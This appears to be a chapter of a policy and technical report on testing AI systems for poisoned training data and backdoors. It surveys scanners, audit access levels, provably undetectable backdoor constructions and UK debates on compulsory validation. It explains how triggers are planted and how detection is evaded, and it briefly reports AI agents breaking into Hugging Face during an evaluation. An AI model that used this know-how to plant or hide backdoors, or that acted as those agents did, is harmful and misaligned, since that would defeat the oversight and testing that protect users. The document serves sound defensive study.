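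Filters generally do worse against attackers who know how the filters work. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors that easily caught a simple backdoor in a language model did worse on a model built to evade them. A supplier's test results therefore measure how a filter performs against the attacks tested, and a better-informed attacker may get past it.

None of these checks can establish a supplier's claim that "this dataset is free from poisoned data". A more honest statement would describe the filter's trial in enough detail for a buyer to repeat it. It would identify the version of the dataset, the filter and its settings, and the kinds of attack tested. It would also report how many items were planted, what share of them the filter caught, what share of harmless items it wrongly flagged, and whether the people who planted the test items knew how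 the filter worked.

If a reviewer checks a random sample of n documents and finds no poison, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that the poisoned share of the collection is below roughly 3/n, provided that the reviewer would have recognised the poison. For a sample of 10,000, the limit is 0.03%. In a collection of 100 million documents, up to 30,000 could still be poisoned, which is 120 times as many as the experiment needed. The supplier would have to check 1.2 million documents to bring that number down to 250.

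The statement should also say what the filter removed and from which sources. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for datasets that combine media such as pictures and text, notes that filtering can remove legitimate examples at different rates from different sources and so change the make-up of the data. A malware-detection company's filter might delete most of the programs that small firms wrote for their own use because those programs are unusual, and the detector would then raise false alarms at those firms. The paper adds that removing an item doesn't prove that its contributor meant harm. If only one flag in 445 is correct, a company that accused the contributor of every flagged item would nearly always be wrong.

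### Why vetting is still worthwhile

Companies still have reason to vet their data. Most of the figures above concern content filters, but a company can also control who contributes, which doesn't depend on a filter recognising a planted file. If the malware company takes harmless programs only from publishers it knows, an attacker has to compromise a publisher or become one. Fewer people can do that, and it leaves more evidence.

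Even crude filtering makes an attack harder. At the rates Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in an unfiltered collection would have to try about 10,000 web pages. Ordinary quality filters raise that to about 190,000. The filters don't have to distinguish poisoned pages from clean ones, because the attack depends on how many poisoned documents get through, and the filters remove documents of both kinds. They help less against an attacker who prepares well. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run published filters themselves, so an attacker could test comments before posting them.

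The defender also has one advantage in timing. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. A company that keeps a dated copy of its training data can run next year's filter on it, and the attacker can no longer change that copy. If the filter or a customer's complaint leads to a planted document, the company can use its provenance records to find everything else from the same source, delete it all and retrain. Without those records, the company could use a tracing method, but it would first need a prompt that triggers the planted behaviour.

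## What can an outside tester establish about a finished system?

An outside tester can measure quite precisely how often a system fails on inputs like the ones tested. A tester who has the model's files may also find a backdoor, but no current test can show that a large language model has none. How much the tester can establish depends largely on what the developer provides.

### Levels of access

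Besides black-box and white-box access, software testers speak of grey-box access, which gives the tester some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) introduced two more categories. With "de facto white-box" access, the tester can run any test on the model's internals but cannot copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, including code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. A tester can have extensive documentation but no access to the weights, or the reverse.

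For questions about tampering, it helps to separate the training records from the data:

| Access | What the tester can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Run test files, count errors, guess at triggers | Whether an untested input sets off a hidden behaviour |
| The model's internals | Scan for backdoors, search systematically for inputs that cause failures, fine-tune the model to bring out suppressed abilities | Which data taught the model its behaviour |
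| Training records | Check whether the claimed data really produced the model | Whether that data was fit to learn from |
| The data itself | Examine sources, look for suspicious items, trace a known fault to its origin | How the finished model behaves |

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a hospital association hires a laboratory to test the malware detector. The laboratory has black-box access. It runs 3,000 pieces of malware through the detector, which catches every one. If the detector's true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

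p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the detector misses less than about 0.1% of malware, but this holds only for malware like the samples. If the laboratory collected the samples last year, the detector may miss a larger share of this year's malware.

The laboratory's figure doesn't cover backdoors, because it describes files drawn at random. An attacker who knows the trigger will put it in every file, so the detector will miss all of that attacker's malware even though the figure is correct.

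Running more tests helps little. If one malware sample in a million contained the trigger, 3,000 tests would have a 0.3% chance of including it, and the laboratory would need about 3 million tests to raise the chance to 95%. Guessing the trigger is even less practical for language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about a billion years to try them all.

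Black-box tests still have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being tested. The same test works whatever is inside the product, and the results reflect how it would behave in use. Black-box testing is probably the right place to start on NCC Group's question of whether a security product is effective.

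Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but point out that the results depend on which inputs the tester thinks to try. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box tests can demonstrate that a failure exists, but no finite number of queries can rule out others.

### Why developers refuse, and what might change their minds

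With white-box access, the tester can calculate gradients for the input as well as for the weights. The input gradients show which small changes to an input would push the model towards a chosen answer, so the tester can search in a promising direction, while a black-box tester has to guess. Casper and colleagues compare black-box auditing to evaluating software without reading its source code.

Casper and colleagues found that all publicly known outside audits of the leading AI systems had been black-box as of early 2024. Developers worry that an auditor could leak the model or their trade secrets, and that criminals could misuse a leaked model. Another reason for them to resist a thorough audit is that it might expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal claims. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be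 better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

They propose several ways to reduce the risk of leaks:

- The auditor works through a remote interface that runs white-box tests on the developer's servers but never releases the weights.
- The auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones.
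- The auditor works at the developer's premises in a secure room, much as nuclear inspectors visit the plants they inspect.
- Contracts and laws punish auditors who leak secrets or have conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

The remote interface is hard to build because some combinations of internal values would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. The secure room seems the most practical option for a thorough audit, though it is expensive. It resembles the confidential audits that Powell and Oswald recommended to British security agencies. These arrangements address the fear of leaks, but they don't give a developer with something to hide a reason to let the auditor in.

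More access is also no guarantee of a better answer. Casper and colleagues say so themselves, and the search for backdoors bears them out.

### Searching for backdoors

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. It focused on finished models because organisations often get them from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

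In weight analysis, the tester looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. This is quick and works best on small models when the tester has reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. Methods for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another and needed substantial reworking.

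The programme also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to associate cows with grass, just as the tank detector learned to recognise clouds, and an attacker can exploit this association like a planted trigger. A detector's alarm therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data. A hospital would want the fault fixed in either case, but the distinction matters a great deal to a supplier accused of sabotage.

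Reese and colleagues write that, for large language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

Less than two weeks later, a Microsoft team published a scanner that avoids searching through all possible inputs. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, had noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples particularly well and can be made to recite them. The scanner works in four steps:

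1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and records how the model continues. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing words.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score, keeping the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
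4. It checks whether any of the ten drastically changes the model's answers to other ordinary prompts.

In simplified form, the score is

L = γA + δH + ζB.

A measures how strongly the prompt's words draw on the candidate string inside the model. H is the entropy of the answer, or how unpredictable it is, and B is how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The Greek letters are weights that the team chose. All three terms tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model largely processes it separately from the prompt and then gives a predictable answer that differs from its usual one.

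The team tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence after a trigger, and it found 36 of them. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In the cases it missed, the trigger either had not emerged from the recited text or was not among the final ten. A scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments often set off the behaviour too.

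The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. With so few models, though, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, by the formula used for the malware tests. The rate matters because Microsoft designed the scanner to screen models in bulk. If one model in 1,000 on a public site had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, about eleven out of twelve alarms would be false.

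The team also ran two rival scanners. On the 36 models used to compare ICLScan with the new scanner, ICLScan found 13 and the new scanner found 31, even though the team had supplied ICLScan with the planted behaviour. Researchers may not get the best results from their rivals' methods, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the first three steps but less so of the last, where they used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A tester who didn't think of insecure code would not have measured it. The models they tested were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and had acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner needs the model files and works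 best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

Backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test was not a full run of Microsoft's scanner, but the later steps would have had very little relevant text to analyse. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the harmful behaviour, tried to work out triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

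Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, at least in the variety of models, in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. No method reliably exposed every backdoor.

Three gradient-based search methods, which white-box access makes possible, never recovered a planted trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training in general. A much simpler method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. It tried about 24,000 candidate triggers on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the harmful behaviour.

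However, Hughes and colleagues made the look-up much easier by putting the real trigger on the list and placing each candidate where the trigger had been during training. A real tester could reasonably hope to find a single-word trigger such as "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary, which would take around 3.6 million queries for a list of this size. Trying every pair of words from the same list would take 86 billion. The look-up gave the best result in the study with only black-box access, the weakest form of access, but it relied on a list that already contained the trigger.

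Hughes and colleagues found that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak, which is an indirect warning sign of poisoning. A tester could investigate such a model further without knowing the trigger, although poor safety training might have the same effect.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with the changes in clean models. It flagged every backdoor in the paper, but in one test it also flagged two of six clean models, which had learned in smaller steps than the clean models used to set the alarm threshold. After a correction for the size of the changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. The models were small, and for one family the threshold was based on a single clean model. The two false alarms are a good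 reason to distrust any false-alarm rate measured on models that all came from the same training recipe.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest supplier can add a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will detect, so better scanners will not solve the whole problem.

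The idea is to build a digital signature into the trigger. Suppose the detector's supplier adds a hidden rule that treats one part of a file as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the detector answers "benign". Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who stumbled on a triggering file would have to have forged one. Let T be any efficient tester that sends queries to a system and then gives a verdict, F the clean detector and F_b the backdoored one. The result is roughly that

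|Pr[T says "backdoored" about F_b] − Pr[T says "backdoored" about F]|

is so small that it makes no practical difference. "Efficient" excludes testers that need an astronomical amount of computing, such as one that tries every possible key.

This construction works for any model, but an inspector who could read the model might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction that is undetectable even to someone with the architecture, weights and training data. The supplier uses the prescribed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Neither vetting the data nor inspecting the model would reveal the tampering.

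The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, for example that nobody can forge signatures efficiently. They concern systems that sort inputs into categories, and the second construction covers only certain learning algorithms that start from randomly chosen features. The proofs don't show that backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable. Both constructions also require control over the training itself, which somebody who plants comments on web pages doesn't have. The result matters most to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier, since it rules out certifying from queries alone that a system has no backdoor.

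### Checking what a developer says about its training data

A buyer may want to know what data a model learned from even when the developer won't publish it. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers tended to make general claims about their data that nobody could verify. There are a few ways to test such claims, all still at an early stage.

The most developed method is to replay part of the training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), the developer gives an auditor the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Repeating the entire run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the developer claims to have used next, and checks whether the result is close to the following checkpoint.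 Small differences are normal because hardware introduces some noise.

To decide which segments to replay, the auditor uses a cheaper test based on memorisation. For a training item d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out items − loss on d.

M tends to peak just after the model has trained on d and then declines. If the developer invented a checkpoint or left out much of the data it claims to have used, the peak will be missing or too weak.

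A developer might also try to invent a false dataset that fits the finished model. To prevent this, the method derives the model's starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one character would scramble the entire order. This would also restrict a supplier who wanted to tamper with the random numbers, as in the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues. The developer still keeps some choice over the starting value.

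The new tests take about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training when the auditor samples 1% of the data. Replaying one segment would add about 5.6% in the main experiment, which divided the training of a model with 124 million parameters into 18 segments. Choi and colleagues also observed the memorisation effect in models of up to 1 billion parameters, and it was clearer in larger models.

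Choi and colleagues caught a developer who secretly added data from another source equal to 5% of one segment. Each segment contained about 492 million tokens, so the added data came to nearly 25 million. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues would make up less than 0.1% of such a segment. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns partly from its own attempts, because nobody knows the data from those attempts in advance.

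An honest developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would pass every one of these tests, because the records would be true.

Developers may also refuse to hand over their records. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a similar replay for a public trust that would license data to AI companies, and it expects commercial concerns to make developers hesitate.

Inferring the data from the model's behaviour requires much less cooperation. *Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS* (Xu, 2023) describes a method for customers who pay for a model trained on data they never see. The inspector trains several "shadow" models on data whose origins, such as the person or organisation that produced it, are known. The inspector learns how a model's answers differ when its training data included a given origin, then looks for the same pattern in the answers of the supplier's model.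 A hospital could use this to check whether a supplier that charged for hospital data had used any.

Xu designed the method to estimate how diverse and fair a dataset is, and reports sound results for one language application. The method assumes that the inspector can sample from the same population as the developer, which is often difficult. An attacker's newly written documents would not be in the inspector's sample, so the inspector would have no pattern to look for.

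A third possibility is to run the auditor's program on the data without giving the auditor the data. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer give the auditor only hashes of the data and weights, and supply the full files on a computer cluster with no outside connection. The auditor's program would check the files against the hashes, run the tests and release only the results. This would address the fear of leaks better than a confidentiality agreement does, but both sides would have to trust the hardware and agree on what the program may report. Choi and colleagues left this scheme for future work. A purely cryptographic proof of the whole training run would remove the need for trust, but they judged it too slow to be practical.

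| Method | Cost | Largest model shown | Would it expose 250 poisoned documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying training records | 1.3% of training for the quick tests, plus about 5.6% per replayed segment in the main experiment | 124 million parameters for the main tests, 1 billion for memorisation | No |
| Inferring origins from behaviour | Training several shadow models; Xu gives no figure | Xu gives no size | Only if the inspector already had data of the same origin |
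| Running the audit on a protected cluster | Not measured | None | Only if the auditor's program could recognise them |

Direct access to both the data and the model would be more useful than any of these for finding a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner produces at most ten candidate triggers, and searching the whole training text for ten strings is easy. If one of them appeared in 250 documents and gibberish followed it every time, the auditor would have the trigger, the planted documents and a good start on finding their source. Neither the scanner nor the content filters described earlier can do this alone.

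### When to test again

A test result applies to the version the tester examined. If the malware company retrains its detector every week and a laboratory tests it once a year, 51 of the 52 versions reach customers without an outside test. The laboratory should at least record a hash of the model file, so a hospital can check whether it is running the version that passed.

The periodic validation that NCC Group suggested suits tests of effectiveness. For tampering, it is better to tie the tests to events:

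- **Any change to the weights.** Even a small round of fine-tuning can introduce a backdoor, so the standard tests and a scan should come before release.
- **A new data source or base model.** This calls for an examination of records and data as well, since the new material may come from people nobody has checked.
- **Discovery of a bad source.** Every version that trained on it needs testing, including versions that passed earlier.
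- **A new attack or a better scanner.** Models still in use need another scan even if nobody has changed them. A model that passed in 2025 had never faced Microsoft's scanner.
- **An unexplained change in behaviour.** Reese and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for this.

The tester should examine the version customers will receive, after all training is complete, because later training weakens some backdoors and leaves others in place.

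Most companies could not afford a full white-box audit every week. They could instead run automated tests on each weekly version and bring in outsiders for a deeper examination when they change a source or a base model. The laboratory would need to keep its samples secret and replace some each time, because a company that has seen the test files can add them to its training data.

Frequent scans also produce more false alarms. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models and each weekly result is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%. The results would not be independent in practice, because successive versions of the same detector are similar, and a harmless quirk might set off the alarm every week. The company and the laboratory should agree beforehand on who investigates an alarm and whether the release waits, because otherwise staff will probably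 learn to ignore alarms.

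## Should outside validation be compulsory, and who would do it?

In Britain, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to let outsiders test their systems and how much to show them. Parliamentary committees have moved towards compulsory testing since 2023, but mainly for the most powerful models, and they have been concerned with dangers other than poisoned data.

### What NCC Group asked for in 2023

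In September 2023, NCC Group sent evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was examining large language models. According to its own summary, the company asked for continuous assurance of these models throughout their lives, with third-party validation made mandatory "where the risk profile necessitates". It did not specify in the summary who would judge the risk. In 2017, the company had only suggested that mandatory validation be considered.

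The company's other 2017 proposal, that operators vet their data supply chains, is not among the requests in the summary. The only request about data was to make British datasets easier for developers to use, so that models would reflect British languages and values and pick up fewer biases from elsewhere. That may be a good idea, but developers who take data from more places have more to vet.

Chris Anley, NCC Group's chief scientist, appeared before the committee later that month. According to NCC Group's *Security of large language models (LLMs)* (2023), he recommended that the government "promote" third-party validation, along with transparent processes and benchmarks for security measures. A government can promote testing without requiring it, for example through a subsidy or a preference in its own purchasing, so his oral recommendation was milder than the written one.

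### What the committee recommended

The committee published its report in February 2024. The same day, NCC Group (2024) claimed in a news headline that the committee "Adopts NCC Group's Recommendations". In the text below, the company claimed only that the report "reflects NCC Group's insights into the threat landscape".

*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, cites NCC Group on how criminals might use or attack language models, in a passage that mentions poisoned training data in half a sentence. It also reports Anley's view that the models made attackers more efficient without transforming what they could do. The paragraphs that recommend mandatory tests and auditing standards do not cite the company. They draw on many others, including the Law Society, the British Standards Institution and an entrepreneur named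 Baoli Zhao, who wanted "mandatory compliance testing". Some of the largest technology companies had also called for testing regimes. NCC Group may still have influenced the committee, since footnotes do not always show what persuaded its members.

The recommendations also differ from what the company requested:

| | NCC Group's request | The committee's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Language models whose risk warrants it | "High-risk high-impact" models |
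| What becomes compulsory | Third-party validation | Safety tests, with the results going to the Government |
| Who tests | A third party | Nobody named for the mandatory tests; accredited private auditors suggested for audits in general |
| When | Throughout the model's life | Mainly before release, with powers to recall a model later |
| Training data | Easier access to British datasets | Data provenance mentioned as a possible subject for standards |

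The committee in effect split NCC Group's request for compulsory outside validation. It wanted compulsory tests, with benchmarks developed by the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), but did not say that an outsider must run them. A developer could therefore run the tests itself and submit the results, which would be a first-party assessment. The committee also wanted outside auditors, but did not call for audits to be compulsory.

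The committee also wanted the mandatory tests for a different purpose, to let the Government block or recall a model that posed a credible threat to public safety. A test of whether a model helps people to make a pathogen would not show whether someone had planted a trigger in its training text. A malware detector, the kind of product that worried NCC Group in 2017, might not be tested at all. The committee considered choosing which models to test by their size, computing power, cost or capabilities, and thought a combination might work best. A small program that only labels files would score low on most of these measures, even if every hospital in the country relied on it.

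The committee also thought that extensive legislation aimed solely at language models was premature. This is hard to reconcile with mandatory tests and powers of recall, which would presumably need a law, though perhaps the committee had a short, narrow one in mind.

### Later inquiries

Three months later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) recommended accepting that some models will remain unexplainable and concentrating on "interrogating and verifying their outputs". This amounts to black-box testing, which cannot rule out a backdoor. The committee organised its advice around twelve challenges of AI governance, none of which is deliberate tampering with training data. The closest is about bias in datasets.

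The MPs were more cautious about compulsion than the peers. They wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. They had some reason to expect this, because the AI Safety Institute had reportedly struggled to get access to unreleased models, which the MPs called a major concern "if accurate".

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence is an informal group of MPs and peers, so its findings carry less weight than a select committee's. It held an evidence meeting on security and privacy in March 2025. In its findings in *AI, Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025), the group warns that attackers can exploit weak sub-suppliers and wants developers to explain more clearly how they build their systems, but it does not call for outside testing.

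Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, nevertheless gave the group a good example of what testing in a real setting can reveal. A hospital in Aberdeen tried out a tool for diagnosing breast cancer. The tool found early signs of cancer that radiologists had missed in 11 women, but it also raised many false alarms. Kleinman attributed these to its lack of access to earlier scans, in which doctors had already judged some changes harmless. A developer that tested the tool only on isolated scans could easily miss this problem. The hospital was a prospective user, so this was a second-party check, and Kleinman did not suggest that any law had required it.

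The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, has gone furthest on this question. James Drayson, who runs a small British developer called Locai Labs, gave evidence at its session *Human rights and the regulation of AI* on 14 January 2026 (the transcript misprints the year as 2025). He described a "Wild West" in which each company decides for itself which tests are right before release. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who advises companies on responsible AI, wanted continuous assurance instead of periodic compliance checks.

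Firth-Butterfield also raised a data integrity problem that involves no attacker. If someone in the health service saves a false statement from a chatbot in its records, an AI system may later treat it as fact. An annual test of the chatbot would not reveal this, because the model has not changed and the fault lies in the records. The health service would need to record which entries a machine wrote.

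According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, a lawyers' summary of the September 2026 report, the committee recommended an AI Bill under which high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. A new oversight body would test systems and could order their withdrawal. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute, which currently has no statutory powers.

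The committee also wanted developers to disclose their data sources and pass enough information down the supply chain for users to run their own checks. A hospital could then get a proper answer to the 2017 white paper's question about assurances in the data supply chain. Mondaq's summary of the committee's concerns about data covers bias and privacy but not sabotage. Even a complete list of sources would not reveal planted text. The Government has until 14 November 2026 to reply.

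### The case for compulsion

Buyers often cannot judge the models they buy. Zoë Webster, who directed data and AI at the telecoms company BT, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that BT might be held accountable for a model despite having "no idea what data it was trained on, how it was tested". A hospital would know even less than a large technical company like BT.

This is a good argument for making test results available, but a weaker one for making validation compulsory. Voluntary certificates would help just as much if buyers insisted on them and could tell good ones from bad. The committee wanted the Government to encourage this by requiring bidders for public contracts to show that they meet high standards. In British healthcare, where the main buyer is public, such a rule could achieve much of what a law would.

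Purchasing rules work less well when the harm falls on people outside the sale, because a buyer has little reason to pay for tests that protect others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights took OpenAI's security incident that month as evidence that AI systems can override instructions and spread harm if nobody checks them.

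The incident also shows that testing can be risky. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents broke in during a cyber evaluation. A law that required more tests of dangerous abilities would also need to set rules for containing the models being tested.

One alternative is to make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how much testing is worthwhile. This might fail because of what the Alan Turing Institute described to the peers as a problem of "many hands", in which so many parties build, adapt and use a model that it is hard to say who is responsible. Poisoned data adds another party, the attacker, who may never be identified. The damage could also exceed what a company can pay. The committee's threshold for a catastrophe included financial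 losses above £10 billion.

There is also some evidence that companies skip voluntary checks, including the AI Safety Institute's reported difficulties, although the MPs could not confirm these. The peers added that the leaders who make a promise may leave before they keep it, and cited the upheaval at OpenAI in late 2023 as a sign of how suddenly a company's leadership can change. They also noted that Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese firms. Voluntary testing plausibly starts sooner, and developers may be more open with a partner than with an inspector, but it does nothing about companies that don't take part.

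### The case against compulsion

Compulsory tests would burden small firms most. Drayson said that Locai had raised £1 million in total. A hypothetical £100,000 outside audit would use a tenth of that, and the next major version might need another. The same bill would be negligible for OpenAI. Even so, Drayson agreed that developers of general-purpose models should have specific legal obligations, though the committee did not ask him about paying for outside audits.

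The usual proposal is to make validation duties proportionate to risk, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended. This is better than exempting firms by size, because a company with five employees may sell a malware detector that protects 200 hospitals, and exempting it would leave those hospitals without the benefit of a test. A public subsidy for testing would help the company without lowering the standard.

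Developers also worry about their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues proposed secure rooms, remote interfaces and penalties for leaks, which would deal with much of this worry. It is most reasonable when the outside laboratory also works for a competitor, so a law could require testers to declare such clients and let the developer object.

Box-ticking is a more serious problem. The peers warned against it, and one of their witnesses, Adriano Koshiyama, expected that it would be hard to agree on a pass mark. Once a law sets a pass mark, companies have a reason to train for the test. For a malware detector, testing on secret samples that are replaced regularly would prevent this.

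It is less clear what tests a language model should have to pass. Angela McLean, the Government's Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee's 2023 inquiry that there were not yet AI tests comparable even to the first stage of trials for a new medicine. Methods have improved since, but the backdoor scanners described earlier still miss some backdoors. For now, a law could require developers to submit to tests and disclose the results without setting a pass mark. Buyers would get the evidence without anyone having to claim that a given score meant a model was safe.

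Approval before release also fits badly with products that keep changing. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's commentary on the report, note that AI products are updated regularly and never reach a final version. A company that retrains its detector every week would need 52 approvals a year, or one approval for a version its customers would stop using within days. The regulator could instead approve the company's update procedure and require new outside tests only for the kinds of event listed earlier.

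A shortage of testers may be the best reason to delay compulsory validation. When the peers wrote to ten regulators, they repeatedly found a lack of expertise for technical audits. The medicines regulator, an obvious candidate to examine AI products for hospitals, had the equivalent of 1.5 specialists in AI governance and two data scientists. The equality regulator had no staff in either role. The Financial Conduct Authority had more than 75 data scientists, but people who are good at analysing markets may have no experience of looking for backdoors. In February 2026, regulators described a similar shortage to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports their warning that statutory powers alone would not be enough.

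As an illustration, suppose 500 security products needed an outside test every year, and each test took four people four weeks. One team could do about 12 tests a year, so the country would need roughly 42 teams, or 168 people. Quarterly tests would require nearly 700 people. By comparison, the Government's central teams for supporting AI regulation had 23 staff when the peers asked.

Supporters of compulsory validation can reply that testers will appear once there is a market for them. The committee cited a 2021 review by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, which expected the assurance market to grow significantly. But growth takes time, and if the law took full effect before there were enough good testers, bad ones would get much of the work. It would be better to require validation for a few kinds of product first and add more as laboratories qualify.

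The last objection is that a certificate can create false confidence. A hospital that sees one may stop making its own checks, and an attacker who has planted a backdoor would benefit if the product passed. A careful certificate would state which version the laboratory tested, what access it had, how often the product failed and when the result expires. Many buyers will still check only whether the product passed. There is no complete answer to this, but vendors' own claims also give buyers false confidence, usually with less evidence.

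Compulsory validation is easiest to defend where a product's failure harms outsiders and testers can already measure its performance. Security software meets both conditions, so NCC Group's original emphasis on it looks better founded than a general duty to validate AI. Requiring models to pass a test would do little against poisoned data, because no test can show that a large model is free of backdoors. Companies could, however, comply with a duty to keep provenance records and open them to an outside examiner.

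### Who would do the testing?

The peers thought accredited private auditors could examine AI much as they examine company accounts, which would also give regulators more experts to draw on. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023) asked the Government to invest in a Centre for AI Evaluation. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, a submission to the human rights inquiry, called for an independent agency that would make continuous assessments.

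Ludlam and colleagues doubt that one central body would understand every industry, because fields such as healthcare and legal services use AI very differently. They are probably right about judging results, since a false-alarm rate that is acceptable in a spam filter could be too high for a cancer clinic. But searching for backdoors takes much the same skill in every industry, and few people have it. A central laboratory could do that work and leave the medical regulator to decide what the findings mean for patients.

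Whoever does the testing, its value depends on how independent the testers are. Under the accounting model, the developer pays its auditor, and a laboratory that gets a third of its income from one company will be reluctant to fail that company's product. Developers could instead pay a levy into a common fund from which the regulator pays the laboratories. Public funding would also stop laboratories depending on individual developers for income, but it depends on how much the government is willing to provide. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged the £10 million announced to help regulators respond to AI "clearly insufficient".

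Who chooses the testing laboratory matters as much as who pays it. Suppose nine out of ten accredited laboratories would notice a certain flaw and the tenth would not. A developer that can choose freely may end up using the tenth, even if everyone there is honest. If the regulator assigns one of the ten at random, the flawed product has only a one in ten chance of passing. Random assignment works only once there are enough laboratories that know the type of product being tested.

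A legal duty to submit a model for testing should also specify the tester's level of access. The peers wanted the main regulators to have standard powers to gather information and carry out technical audits. Access to the data records matters most for questions about poisoning, and a law that mentioned only "the model" could easily leave those records out. Karner and colleagues found that outside assurance firms in defence and policing already have this problem.

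The peers recommended sending the results of mandatory tests to the Government and, where appropriate, to regulators. Their recommendation does not mention buyers, who also need the results. If the developer can veto publication, buyers will mostly see favourable results. Publishing everything immediately would also be unwise, because an attacker could use a newly discovered trigger before the developer had removed it. The laboratory could publish the version tested and its error rates at once, and withhold the details of an attack until a fixed date.

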